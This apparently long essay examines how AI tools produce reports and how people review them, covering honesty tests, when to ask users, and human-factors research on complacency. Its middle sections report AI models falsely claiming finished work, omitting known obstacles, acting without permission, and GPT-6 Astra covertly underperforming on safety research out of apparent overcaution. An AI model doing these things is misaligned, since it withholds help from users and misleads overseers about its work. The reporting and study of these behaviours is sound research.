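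Errors in a real script are not independent. If the tool misreads one table, every statement that depends on the table is likely to be wrong. For the same average number of errors, this clustering leaves more episodes free of errors but makes the faulty ones worse. Kelly and colleagues' results on repeated runs suggest that the parent could request the same episode twice and get different mistakes, so a careful check of the first version would be of limited use in judging the second.

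The exam does not measure how often podcasts or reports go wrong. It covers questions that a model answers in one turn, without files or tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model on their panel had failed. That makes the exam harder for models than a random set of easy questions, but a long product involves many steps, and each can introduce an error. The findings on visual perception apply fairly directly to research papers. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A paper's main result is often in a chart, and a tool that misreads the chart may not correct the mistake by reasoning for longer.

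Developers also publish their own accuracy results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September, states that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error, so it concentrates on hard cases. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits even the number of items. The improvement is plausible, but someone deciding how closely to check a report could not work out an error rate from the card.

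### Asking, assuming and proceeding

When a request leaves something out, the system can ask about it, choose and say what it chose, or choose without saying so. The best option depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the parent wanted a ten-minute briefing for the school board rather than a relaxed half-hour for families, and that a wrong guess would waste 20 minutes. Guessing then wastes six minutes on average, so asking is better if the question takes one minute to answer. But if the parent has already gone out, asking could delay the episode by an afternoon, and guessing may be better.

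Stating an assumption lets the user correct a mistake without delaying the work, but it helps only if someone reads it. Suppose a guess has probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong guess that nobody notices causes a loss *L*. The expected loss is *pL* if the assumption is unstated and about *p*(1 − *r*)*L* if it is stated, where *r* is the probability that the user reads the statement in time. This ignores the smaller loss from making the correction. For a parent who opens only the audio file, *r* is close to zero, so stating the assumption is hardly better than leaving it unstated.

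OpenAI and Anthropic have both published principles for when their models should ask the user a question and when they should proceed without an answer. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025), a model that is unsure what the user wants should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate, taking into account the effort and delay they cause. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) also calls for a question when a request is truly ambiguous. It deals more directly than the Model Spec with long unattended tasks, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. On these tasks, Claude should look for ways to ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse.

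The two documents are also similar on honest reporting. Under the Model Spec, a model must not mislead users by deliberately withholding information, and should be open about what it did and how confident it is. Anthropic expects Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, and about its mistakes. Claude may decline part of a task, but it may not present deliberately weaker work as its best. Under either document, the podcast tool could reasonably guess the audience, but it could not present an episode as based on six papers when it knew it had read only five.

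A model still has to apply these general principles to each task, and they do not cover NotebookLM, which runs on Google's models. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had trained GPT-5 to admit its limits or ask for clarification when a task was impossibly large or vague. Agents do stop to ask, but according to the usage logs they tend to ask about choices they recognise as open. A tool that gives the fifth paper ten seconds because it seems like an outlier may not recognise that as a choice.

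OpenAI's system card also reports what happens when a model gets an explicit rule about when to ask. Testers gave models deliberately ambiguous instructions in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and sales software. Without the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as a purchase that nobody had approved, in 18.8% of tests. With a rule that listed the actions requiring approval, the rate was 8.0%. The newer GPT-6 Astra's rate was already 3.4% without the rule and fell only to 3.0% with it. A developer can list in advance actions like buying something or sending an email, but a similar list for editorial choices would be harder to write, because nearly every sentence in a script involves one.

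### Reporting what the system did not do

A short message sent with the episode would serve the parent best. In it, the tool might report that it could not read the sixth paper, assumed a general audience, and took two figures from charts without checking them against the text. Honesty tests measure whether models report information like this unprompted.

A document that the user supplies may not reach the model intact. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay that Claude wrote for Pascal Hetzscholdt's newsletter, lists the common causes: the upload fails, a scanned file contains no readable text, the software cuts off a long document, or a link leads to a login page. The software may then pass empty or damaged text to the model without an error message, and the model can still produce a plausible summary from the file name, the request and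 its general knowledge. Training a model to be honest would not fully solve this, because a model that receives no warning may not detect that anything is missing. The software has to report the failure to the model, which then has to report it to the user.

In the best-known test of what a system reports back, now mainly of historical interest, OpenAI asked its models about charts in scientific papers after removing the charts. Its o3 model, from early 2025, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time. GPT-5, released that August, did so 9% of the time. The drop shows that training can change this behaviour considerably, but the problem may remain in other tasks. Hetzscholdt's essay also cites an outside test in which a later model, GPT-5.5, falsely reported that it had completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

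The closest equivalent for recent models is a test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool does not work. It fails if its final message does not mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In a second test, on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made false reports four times as often as Astra, for example about checks that it had not run. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its own products, so users should see lower rates.

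The card's text gives these results as ratios, which limits their usefulness to a user. A tenfold improvement could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. A parent would have good reason to ask whether the tool had read every paper in the first case, but little reason in the second.

Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes went ahead without asking for permission and did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. According to their system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more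 likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This is one of the more important results in the card for someone who reads little besides the closing message, because they may not learn, for example, that the system was unable to read a paper.

### Covert underperformance

A model can also do less than it could and present the result as ordinary work. OpenAI described this in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its researchers first noticed the problem in August, when GPT-6 Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project to test whether models sabotage their work made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

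To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers changed only the variable and function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. They scored the results against a checklist hidden from the model. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

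Open refusals explain little of the 6-percentage-point gap, which was still 5 points without them. It fell to 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which the model's written reasoning contained an explicit decision to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when the researchers removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI's leading explanation is excessive caution about work that resembles something dangerous, such as training a model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the reasoning did not show. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

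Researchers disagree about how much the motive matters. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon and argues that the model is uncomfortable with certain tasks, not malicious. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replies that an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. Nanda's point is more relevant to the person who receives the work, because an undisclosed omission leaves them with the same incomplete result whatever the motive. In one case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, and Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary.

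The study is weak evidence about ordinary work, such as an episode on school start times, which gives a model no obvious reason for ethical doubt. The same effect seems more likely in a report on pathogens or computer security. OpenAI also searched the reasoning records from its employees' everyday use of Astra for explicit decisions to withhold help without saying so. It found them in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, or about one in 900. Both rates are probably underestimates, because most of the gap in the experiment came from runs with no such explicit decision. As the 16% figure shows, Astra left most of the listed items undone even in the version that raised no concerns, so a user can receive incomplete work from a model that isn't deliberately withholding help.

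The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores on its work, and grew to 6 points as training continued. In some tests, one of the automated graders used in training scored undisclosed partial help above both an open refusal and a complete job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the problem. But any grader that sees only the finished work, like a parent who hears only the finished podcast, will have trouble telling a complete job from one with undisclosed omissions.

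### How much to ask and how much to disclose

Making a model ask and disclose more also has drawbacks. A system that stops to ask about every open choice uses up much of the time the user hoped to save, and can cause approval fatigue. OpenAI has faced a related trade-off. According to Mint, Jain described an improvement on "model laziness", a model's tendency to put less effort into difficult tasks, but the company had to weigh greater persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised action. A model that readily gives up and reports an obstacle is more honest than one that invents a result, but it still leaves the user without the report they needed.

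Caveats need a similar limit, because if every turn of the episode includes "some studies suggest", listeners cannot tell the well-supported finding from the shaky one. OpenAI's system card describes it as an improvement that Astra is less likely to add excessive caveats, but having fewer is better only if the model keeps the ones that matter.

A model that admits ignorance more often can give far fewer wrong answers while losing few correct ones. Hetzscholdt's essay gives OpenAI's results for two small models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Almost anyone writing a report would accept two fewer correct answers per 100 questions in exchange for 49 fewer wrong ones. The questions were unusually hard, though, and a podcast tool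 that declined to cover half of its material would be useless. Unlike a single answer, a long guide, podcast or report can leave out one figure, or mark it as uncertain, and still include the rest.

For the parent's episode, the most useful question is probably who the audience is. Only the parent knows the answer, which affects the whole script, and the tool can ask before starting, while the parent is still at the keyboard. The tool can choose the length and voices itself, because anyone who plays the episode will notice them and can ask for a change. The tool most needs to disclose the unread sixth paper and the disagreement in the fifth, since nothing in the audio would otherwise reveal them.

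Where the system puts the disclosure also matters. The parent may ignore a message beside the download link, and the other families never see it. If the host opens with "We read six papers", every listener hears a false statement. The host could instead say "We read five papers, and one of them disagrees with the rest", which takes about as long and informs listeners even if the parent ignores the message.

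## Why people who supervise reliable automation stop noticing its errors

A system can report that it failed to open a paper, but it can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. A person has to find those mistakes, and people tend to get worse at this as the system gets better. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described this problem decades before chatbots could write reports, mostly with industrial plants and aircraft in mind.

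In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a housing charity has an AI system write a weekly report on local rents. The researcher compares the first eight reports line by line with the official figures and finds no errors. After that, the researcher skims each report and forwards it. In the 31st report, the system takes the average rent from the column for a neighbouring district, and nobody notices.

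### What automation leaves for people to do

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that they still leave people with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In the process plants Bainbridge wrote about, this meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

Bainbridge cites laboratory research showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants required operators to keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The charity's researcher could likewise tick a box marked "figures checked" without taking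 in the figures.

Supervision is also harder when the machine is better at the job than its supervisor. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Reports are easier to check, because the researcher can take the time to look up every figure. But a researcher who skims the report also judges only whether it seems acceptable. They can miss that a rent figure is really the neighbouring district's average, because the number is believable.

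Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A language model that fills a gap with a plausible figure makes its failure hard to notice.

Taking over is hard because the operator has lost track of the process. In manually run plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. How much of that grasp people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss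 most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing of information.

The charity's researcher has made the same shift. The researcher had to find the right column each week when compiling the report by hand, but doesn't have to when reading the finished report. The comparison is limited, because the slower decisions came after the expert system had failed, whereas a silent defect gives the researcher no noticeable failure to react to.

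### Steady performance and divided attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that reliable automation makes people miss its failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed.

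For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants caught the missed ones very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

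The effect therefore appeared only when people had something else to do. This is discouraging for anyone who reviews AI-generated work, since people usually hand over a report so that they can do something else. The effect also appeared after only 20 minutes, far less than the eight weeks the researcher spent checking carefully.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias mainly in terms of attention. People have limited attention, so they move it from the task the machine seems to be handling to the tasks that still need them.

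According to the review, simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The attentional account suggests that practice with a system that is nearly always right mostly teaches people that checking finds nothing, and that an instruction to be careful doesn't remove their other tasks. For example, a researcher who resolves on Monday morning to read the rent report properly still has a funding application due at noon.

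### The rarer the error, the more often people miss it

Airport screeners and radiologists also spend most of their time finding nothing. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that rarity itself makes such searches inaccurate. Searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets appear less often, which is called the prevalence effect. Experimenters have since raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% by changing only how often the target appeared, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Expertise offers little protection, since studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

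Signal detection theory helps explain what changes by separating two parts of a searcher's performance. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how well the person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target. In the standard model, the chance of catching a target is Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and the chance of a false alarm is Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

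A searcher with a sensitivity of 2.56 and a neutral criterion of 0 misses 10% of targets and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless items. If the searcher's sensitivity stays the same but the criterion rises to 0.9, the searcher needs stronger evidence before reporting a target, and so misses 35% of targets and raises false alarms on only 1.5% of harmless items.

Real searchers behave much like this. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches for rare targets and searches for targets that appeared about half the time. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

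Psychologists disagree about what else makes people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes these misses to haste, since people respond faster when targets are rare and catch many of their misses if they can correct a response. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which forcing searchers to slow down did not improve their detection of rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which the target appeared 10% or 50% of the time and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, rereading a report helps only when the reader is paying attention.

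If the prevalence effect holds for AI-generated work, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. The number of errors that reach readers can still fall. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 35%, 65% fewer mistakes get through, because the model's improvement outweighs the reviewer's decline.

With very rare errors, even that gain can disappear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. At those detection rates, players would miss an item that appears in 1% of searches in 8 of every 10,000 searches, and one that appears in 0.15% in about 11.

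Stephen Mitroff, one of the researchers, said the players seemed to adjust to how often each target appeared. A reviewer may likewise adjust to how often each kind of error appears. Someone who fixes a clumsy heading in every rent report, and has never found a wrong figure, could keep noticing bad headings but miss a wrong figure.

The size of the effect in document review is uncertain. A baggage screener can recognize a knife by sight, but a researcher has to check the official table to tell that a rent figure is wrong. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when people learned after every search whether they had been right. They also cite experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which rarity caused no clear shift without feedback. Report reviewers seldom get such feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much rarity affects them.

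### When it makes sense to look less often

The researcher may have been right to check less closely after eight reports without errors. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the idea of complacency. How often a person should look at an instrument depends on how often it goes wrong, how much harm a missed failure would do and what else needs attention. A reliable instrument may need only an occasional look, and even someone who looks as often as they should will miss failures that happen between looks. To prove complacency, an experimenter must therefore set a standard for how often people should look and show that they fell short of it.

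The same objection applies to the prevalence effect. Suppose targets appear in 5% of searches and a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The criterion that minimises total mistakes is then ln(0.95/0.05)/*d′*, which is 1.15 for the searcher described above. With this criterion, the searcher would miss 45% of targets but make mistakes in only 3% of searches, compared with 10% under a neutral criterion. Missing nearly half the targets can therefore be the best policy. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion is 0, and missing that many targets is a serious fault.

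*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and finds the one with the lowest penalty. When it was applied to data from earlier experiments, the results did not clearly support either side. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that growing complacency explained their poor monitoring. The model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good record did not justify checking it less often in that task.

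Parasuraman and colleagues' results partly answer Moray and Inagaki. People with the variable routine caught more failures in the same simulation, so better monitoring was clearly possible. But the extra attention may have left them less for steering or managing fuel, so the better monitoring may not have been worthwhile.

A more serious problem with the objection, at least for documents, is that people can choose the right sampling rate only if they know roughly how often the system fails, and silent defects hide this. If one rent report in ten contained an error, the researcher would still have had a 43% chance (0.9^8) of finding nothing wrong in the first eight. The chance of finding nothing wrong in thirty would have been only 4%, so thirty clean reports would have been much stronger evidence. But the researcher didn't check the other 22, which felt like successes because no one complained,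 and so had no way to find out whether it was a good decision to stop checking.

The objection also leaves open whose interests count, since monitoring that is optimal for the person doing it can still be too light for the people who use the result. Skimming may be the best use of the researcher's morning, but the error harms a tenant who relies on the wrong average to negotiate a lease.

### From trained operators to everyone else

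Results from cockpits and control rooms may not apply to people using chatbots. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, divide the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and specifying an action. Generative AI takes over all four at once, for people with no training, in any subject. They note that the classic effects of automation were found in trained operators doing bounded tasks. One of these is the "lumberjack effect", in which a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. They consider it an open question whether such effects persist, grow or change with generative AI.

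*GenAI as complete cognitive automation* is a commentary with no new experiment, but its caution is reasonable. A plant operator has to keep up with a running process, whereas a reader can stop, go back and look something up. The half-hour limit on watching a display is therefore weak evidence about reading a ten-page guide. It may be more relevant to podcasts, where a listener has to catch one false claim in half an hour of conversation. Training may matter less than Pak and colleagues suggest, since complacency and automation bias affect novices too, and many of the people in visual search experiments also had no training.

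The finding about competing tasks is the most likely to carry over to AI-generated content, and six recent experiments support it. In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz (2026) had 1,370 participants review AI-generated posts, emails and reports in simulated service jobs. They define AI complacency as intentionally not checking the output, and distinguish it from overreliance, which comes from an exaggerated belief in the AI's expertise. By this definition, a complacent employee knows the report may contain errors but decides that other work comes first.

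In the first experiment, participants played employees of a marketing agency who had to accept or reject four posts for a clothing shop. They had the correct details in front of them. One post wrongly stated that the shop was open 24 hours a day, and another promised free shipping on every order. Le and Kunz told some participants to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager. The others only had to do a basic check, with no manager involved.

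People who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent. Each point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting the two false posts by about 75% and 60%, but had no clear effect on whether people accepted the accurate ones. The pattern held among 160 retail workers who reviewed an AI-written summary of customer feedback, and those with more years in the industry were no less complacent. In a later experiment on refund requests, low accountability clearly affected complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants had several other urgent tasks waiting. Parasuraman and colleagues likewise found that people missed failures only when other tasks competed for their attention.

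The evidence that people skipped the check on purpose is weaker. Someone who accepts a false post may have read it carefully and missed the mistake. Le and Kunz's main analyses also rely on how accountable people felt, which their instructions changed only a little in the first experiment (an average rating of 6.07 against 5.63). Together with prior experience of AI, that feeling explained about 7% of the variation in complacency. The estimated route to accepting a false email was stronger through complacency than through overreliance, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

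The distinction matters because people can reverse a decision more easily than they can prevent a lapse of attention. If the charity's researcher chose to skim, a director who asks each week how the figures were checked might change the researcher's mind. The question would help less if the researcher was reading every line while thinking about the funding application. The same person can do both, deciding in week 9 to skim and then, in week 31, looking at the incorrect figure without taking it in.

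### Whether long use erodes the skill of reviewing

Even a motivated and attentive reviewer has to know enough to recognise an error. Bainbridge argued that people gradually lose this knowledge when their work is automated. Experienced plant operators could bring a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again by the time a fault occurs and more skill than usual is needed.

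Bainbridge also argued that people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and that they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could draw on that experience, but their successors could not. Similarly, a researcher who compiled rent reports for ten years may pause at the neighbouring district's average because it seems high, but a successor who has only ever received finished reports has no reason to. This would be true even if skills never faded, because the successor never acquired this one.

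Lost skill may not explain much of what the experiments found. Endsley and Kiris considered it but thought passive processing was more likely to explain people's poorer awareness. In the prevalence studies, people's sensitivity stayed roughly the same when targets were rare, so they could still recognise the targets they were failing to report. But a laboratory session is far too short to show what happens to people's skills over several years of receiving finished work.

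Reviewing is also a form of practice. Someone who checks a report against the official figures every week may come to know those figures better than someone who compiles one report a year. Bainbridge similarly noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the process and thinking about it. But a better system gives its supervisor fewer occasions to intervene, so Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training people.

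Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. The operators seem to have been keeping themselves in practice.

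## Experiments on people reviewing AI-generated work

Researchers have measured how well people review AI-generated work by putting errors into it on purpose and counting the ones that reviewers catch.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output with little checking. Some had done so knowingly, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised only afterwards, one of them because of a citation to an article that did not exist.

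The researchers then gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the fault. In the remaining two, its code passed the check but contained a silent defect. Participants could submit only code that passed the check, but the instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions and did not prove the code correct. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

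The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks with a usable result. Unlike the people who missed failures in the classic complacency experiments, they had no competing task, so divided attention can't be the main reason they missed so many defects.

### Where the checking broke down

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and neither might a test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how close participants came to such a check in each of the 71 tasks.

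| How far the checking got | Tasks | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the compulsory check | 6 | No |
| General checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | No |
| A check of a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | No |
| A check that exposed the defect, but the participant did not realise it | 5 | No |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not repair it | 4 | No |
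| The participant exposed, recognised and repaired the defect | 26 | Yes |
| The participant found and repaired it without a targeted check | 2 | Yes |

Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains few of the 43 failures. But in 29 of those failures, they never checked anything specific to the task. One participant ran the test cases and the compulsory check, and when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated capital and small letters alike, and wrote a test for that requirement, which the code failed.

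In nine tasks, people exposed the defect and still handed in faulty code. This suggests that even the right check can fail, because someone has to interpret the result.

### Which errors people catch

The overall rate was 39%, but it varied widely between defects. Participants fixed the refund error in 9 of 12 tasks, but only 1 of 12 participants fixed a program that wrongly merged two classes when one began exactly as the other ended. The study included only six defects, so a different selection could have produced a much higher or lower average.

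*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026) compared types of error more directly. It showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants had to decide whether the figure above each table, which an AI had supposedly extracted from it, was correct for a given year and category of emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made with such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

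Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. The mistake in the charity's 31st report was of the second kind, so the charity's researcher would have had a good chance of catching it by comparing that one figure with the official table.

When a figure broke one of the rules for a valid answer, participants caught it only 31% of the time, although the rules were on every screen. That is worse than guessing, presumably because the figure appeared in the table, so a simple comparison seemed to confirm it. Lack of knowledge also led participants to reject a correct figure. They could recognise it as correct only if they understood two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and 79% of them got it wrong.

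Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they flagged a figure. These participants flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. The abstract presents this as a sign of reduced engagement, but they also flagged fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). Missed errors may still matter more when someone is reviewing a report, since a false alarm usually takes only the time to look something up.

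The experiment had no group that read the tables without an AI's suggestion, so it can't show how many of the mistakes came from deferring to the AI and how many from the difficulty of the tables.

### Accepting a mistake that is easy to see

The experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used an error that took almost no effort to find. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one student exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one with a single right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the proposal came from a colleague or from an AI, then asked them for their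 own mark.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points away from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had proposed it, and 1.58 points away if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

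The 22% is smaller than it sounds, because the AI label added only about a tenth of the original three-point error. Nearly half of that error remained even when the mark was attributed to a colleague. Most of the remaining error therefore came from teachers' reluctance to move far from a suggested mark, whoever had proposed it. Some teachers may also have had their own reasons for giving a mark between 5 and 8.

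Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers asked about competence after the teachers had chosen their marks. They also report that the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, describe a more complete form of deference called "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the result. Their three experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more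 than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked on seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

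That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, consulting it when it was wrong lowered their accuracy by about 27 percentage points (14.3/0.528). The experiment also could not measure how much scrutiny people applied, so someone who thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

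In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. But they also became much better at solving puzzles without the chatbot, improving from 42.4% to 64.2% on a test puzzle. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they got 45.5% of the puzzles right, nearly 19 points below their score without it. For participants without rewards and feedback, the drop was about 12 points. The rewards and feedback seem to have made people better at puzzles without making a wrong chatbot any less harmful.

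### Better AI and less effort

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier working paper by Dell'Acqua from 2022, tested the idea that people slacken as AI improves. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each for a software engineering job and choose whom to interview. The CVs came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so Dell'Acqua could score each choice. Some recruiters had no help. The others received recommendations from an AI that was correct roughly 99%, 85% or 75% of the time (according to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*), and they knew which of the three they had.

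A simplified example shows why, in Dell'Acqua's theory, a better AI might lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and checking reduces the recruiter's payoff by 0.2 but always reveals the right answer. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, checking is worthwhile (1 − 0.2 = 0.80, against 0.75 for accepting the recommendation), so the recruiter checks every CV and makes no mistakes. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time, accepting is worth 0.85, so the recruiter checks nothing and lets every AI error through. The recruiter is better off with the better AI, but the employer gets worse decisions. In the full model, the AI's recommendations are more certain for some candidates than for others and recruiters check only the doubtful ones, but the same reversal can occur.

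The recruiters' behavior fit the theory. Those with the 75% AI spent more time and effort on each CV than those with the 85% AI, and were less likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Their decisions were also slightly more accurate. Using the paper's results, Collins (2024) calculates in *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% AI.

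A difference of one point is a weak basis for the claim that better AI produces worse decisions. Collins also points out that the measure highlighted in the study's original plan was based on the recruiters' confidence, and that the difference on it was barely statistically significant. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in accuracy, since one was said to have made "a few" mistakes and the other "some". Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

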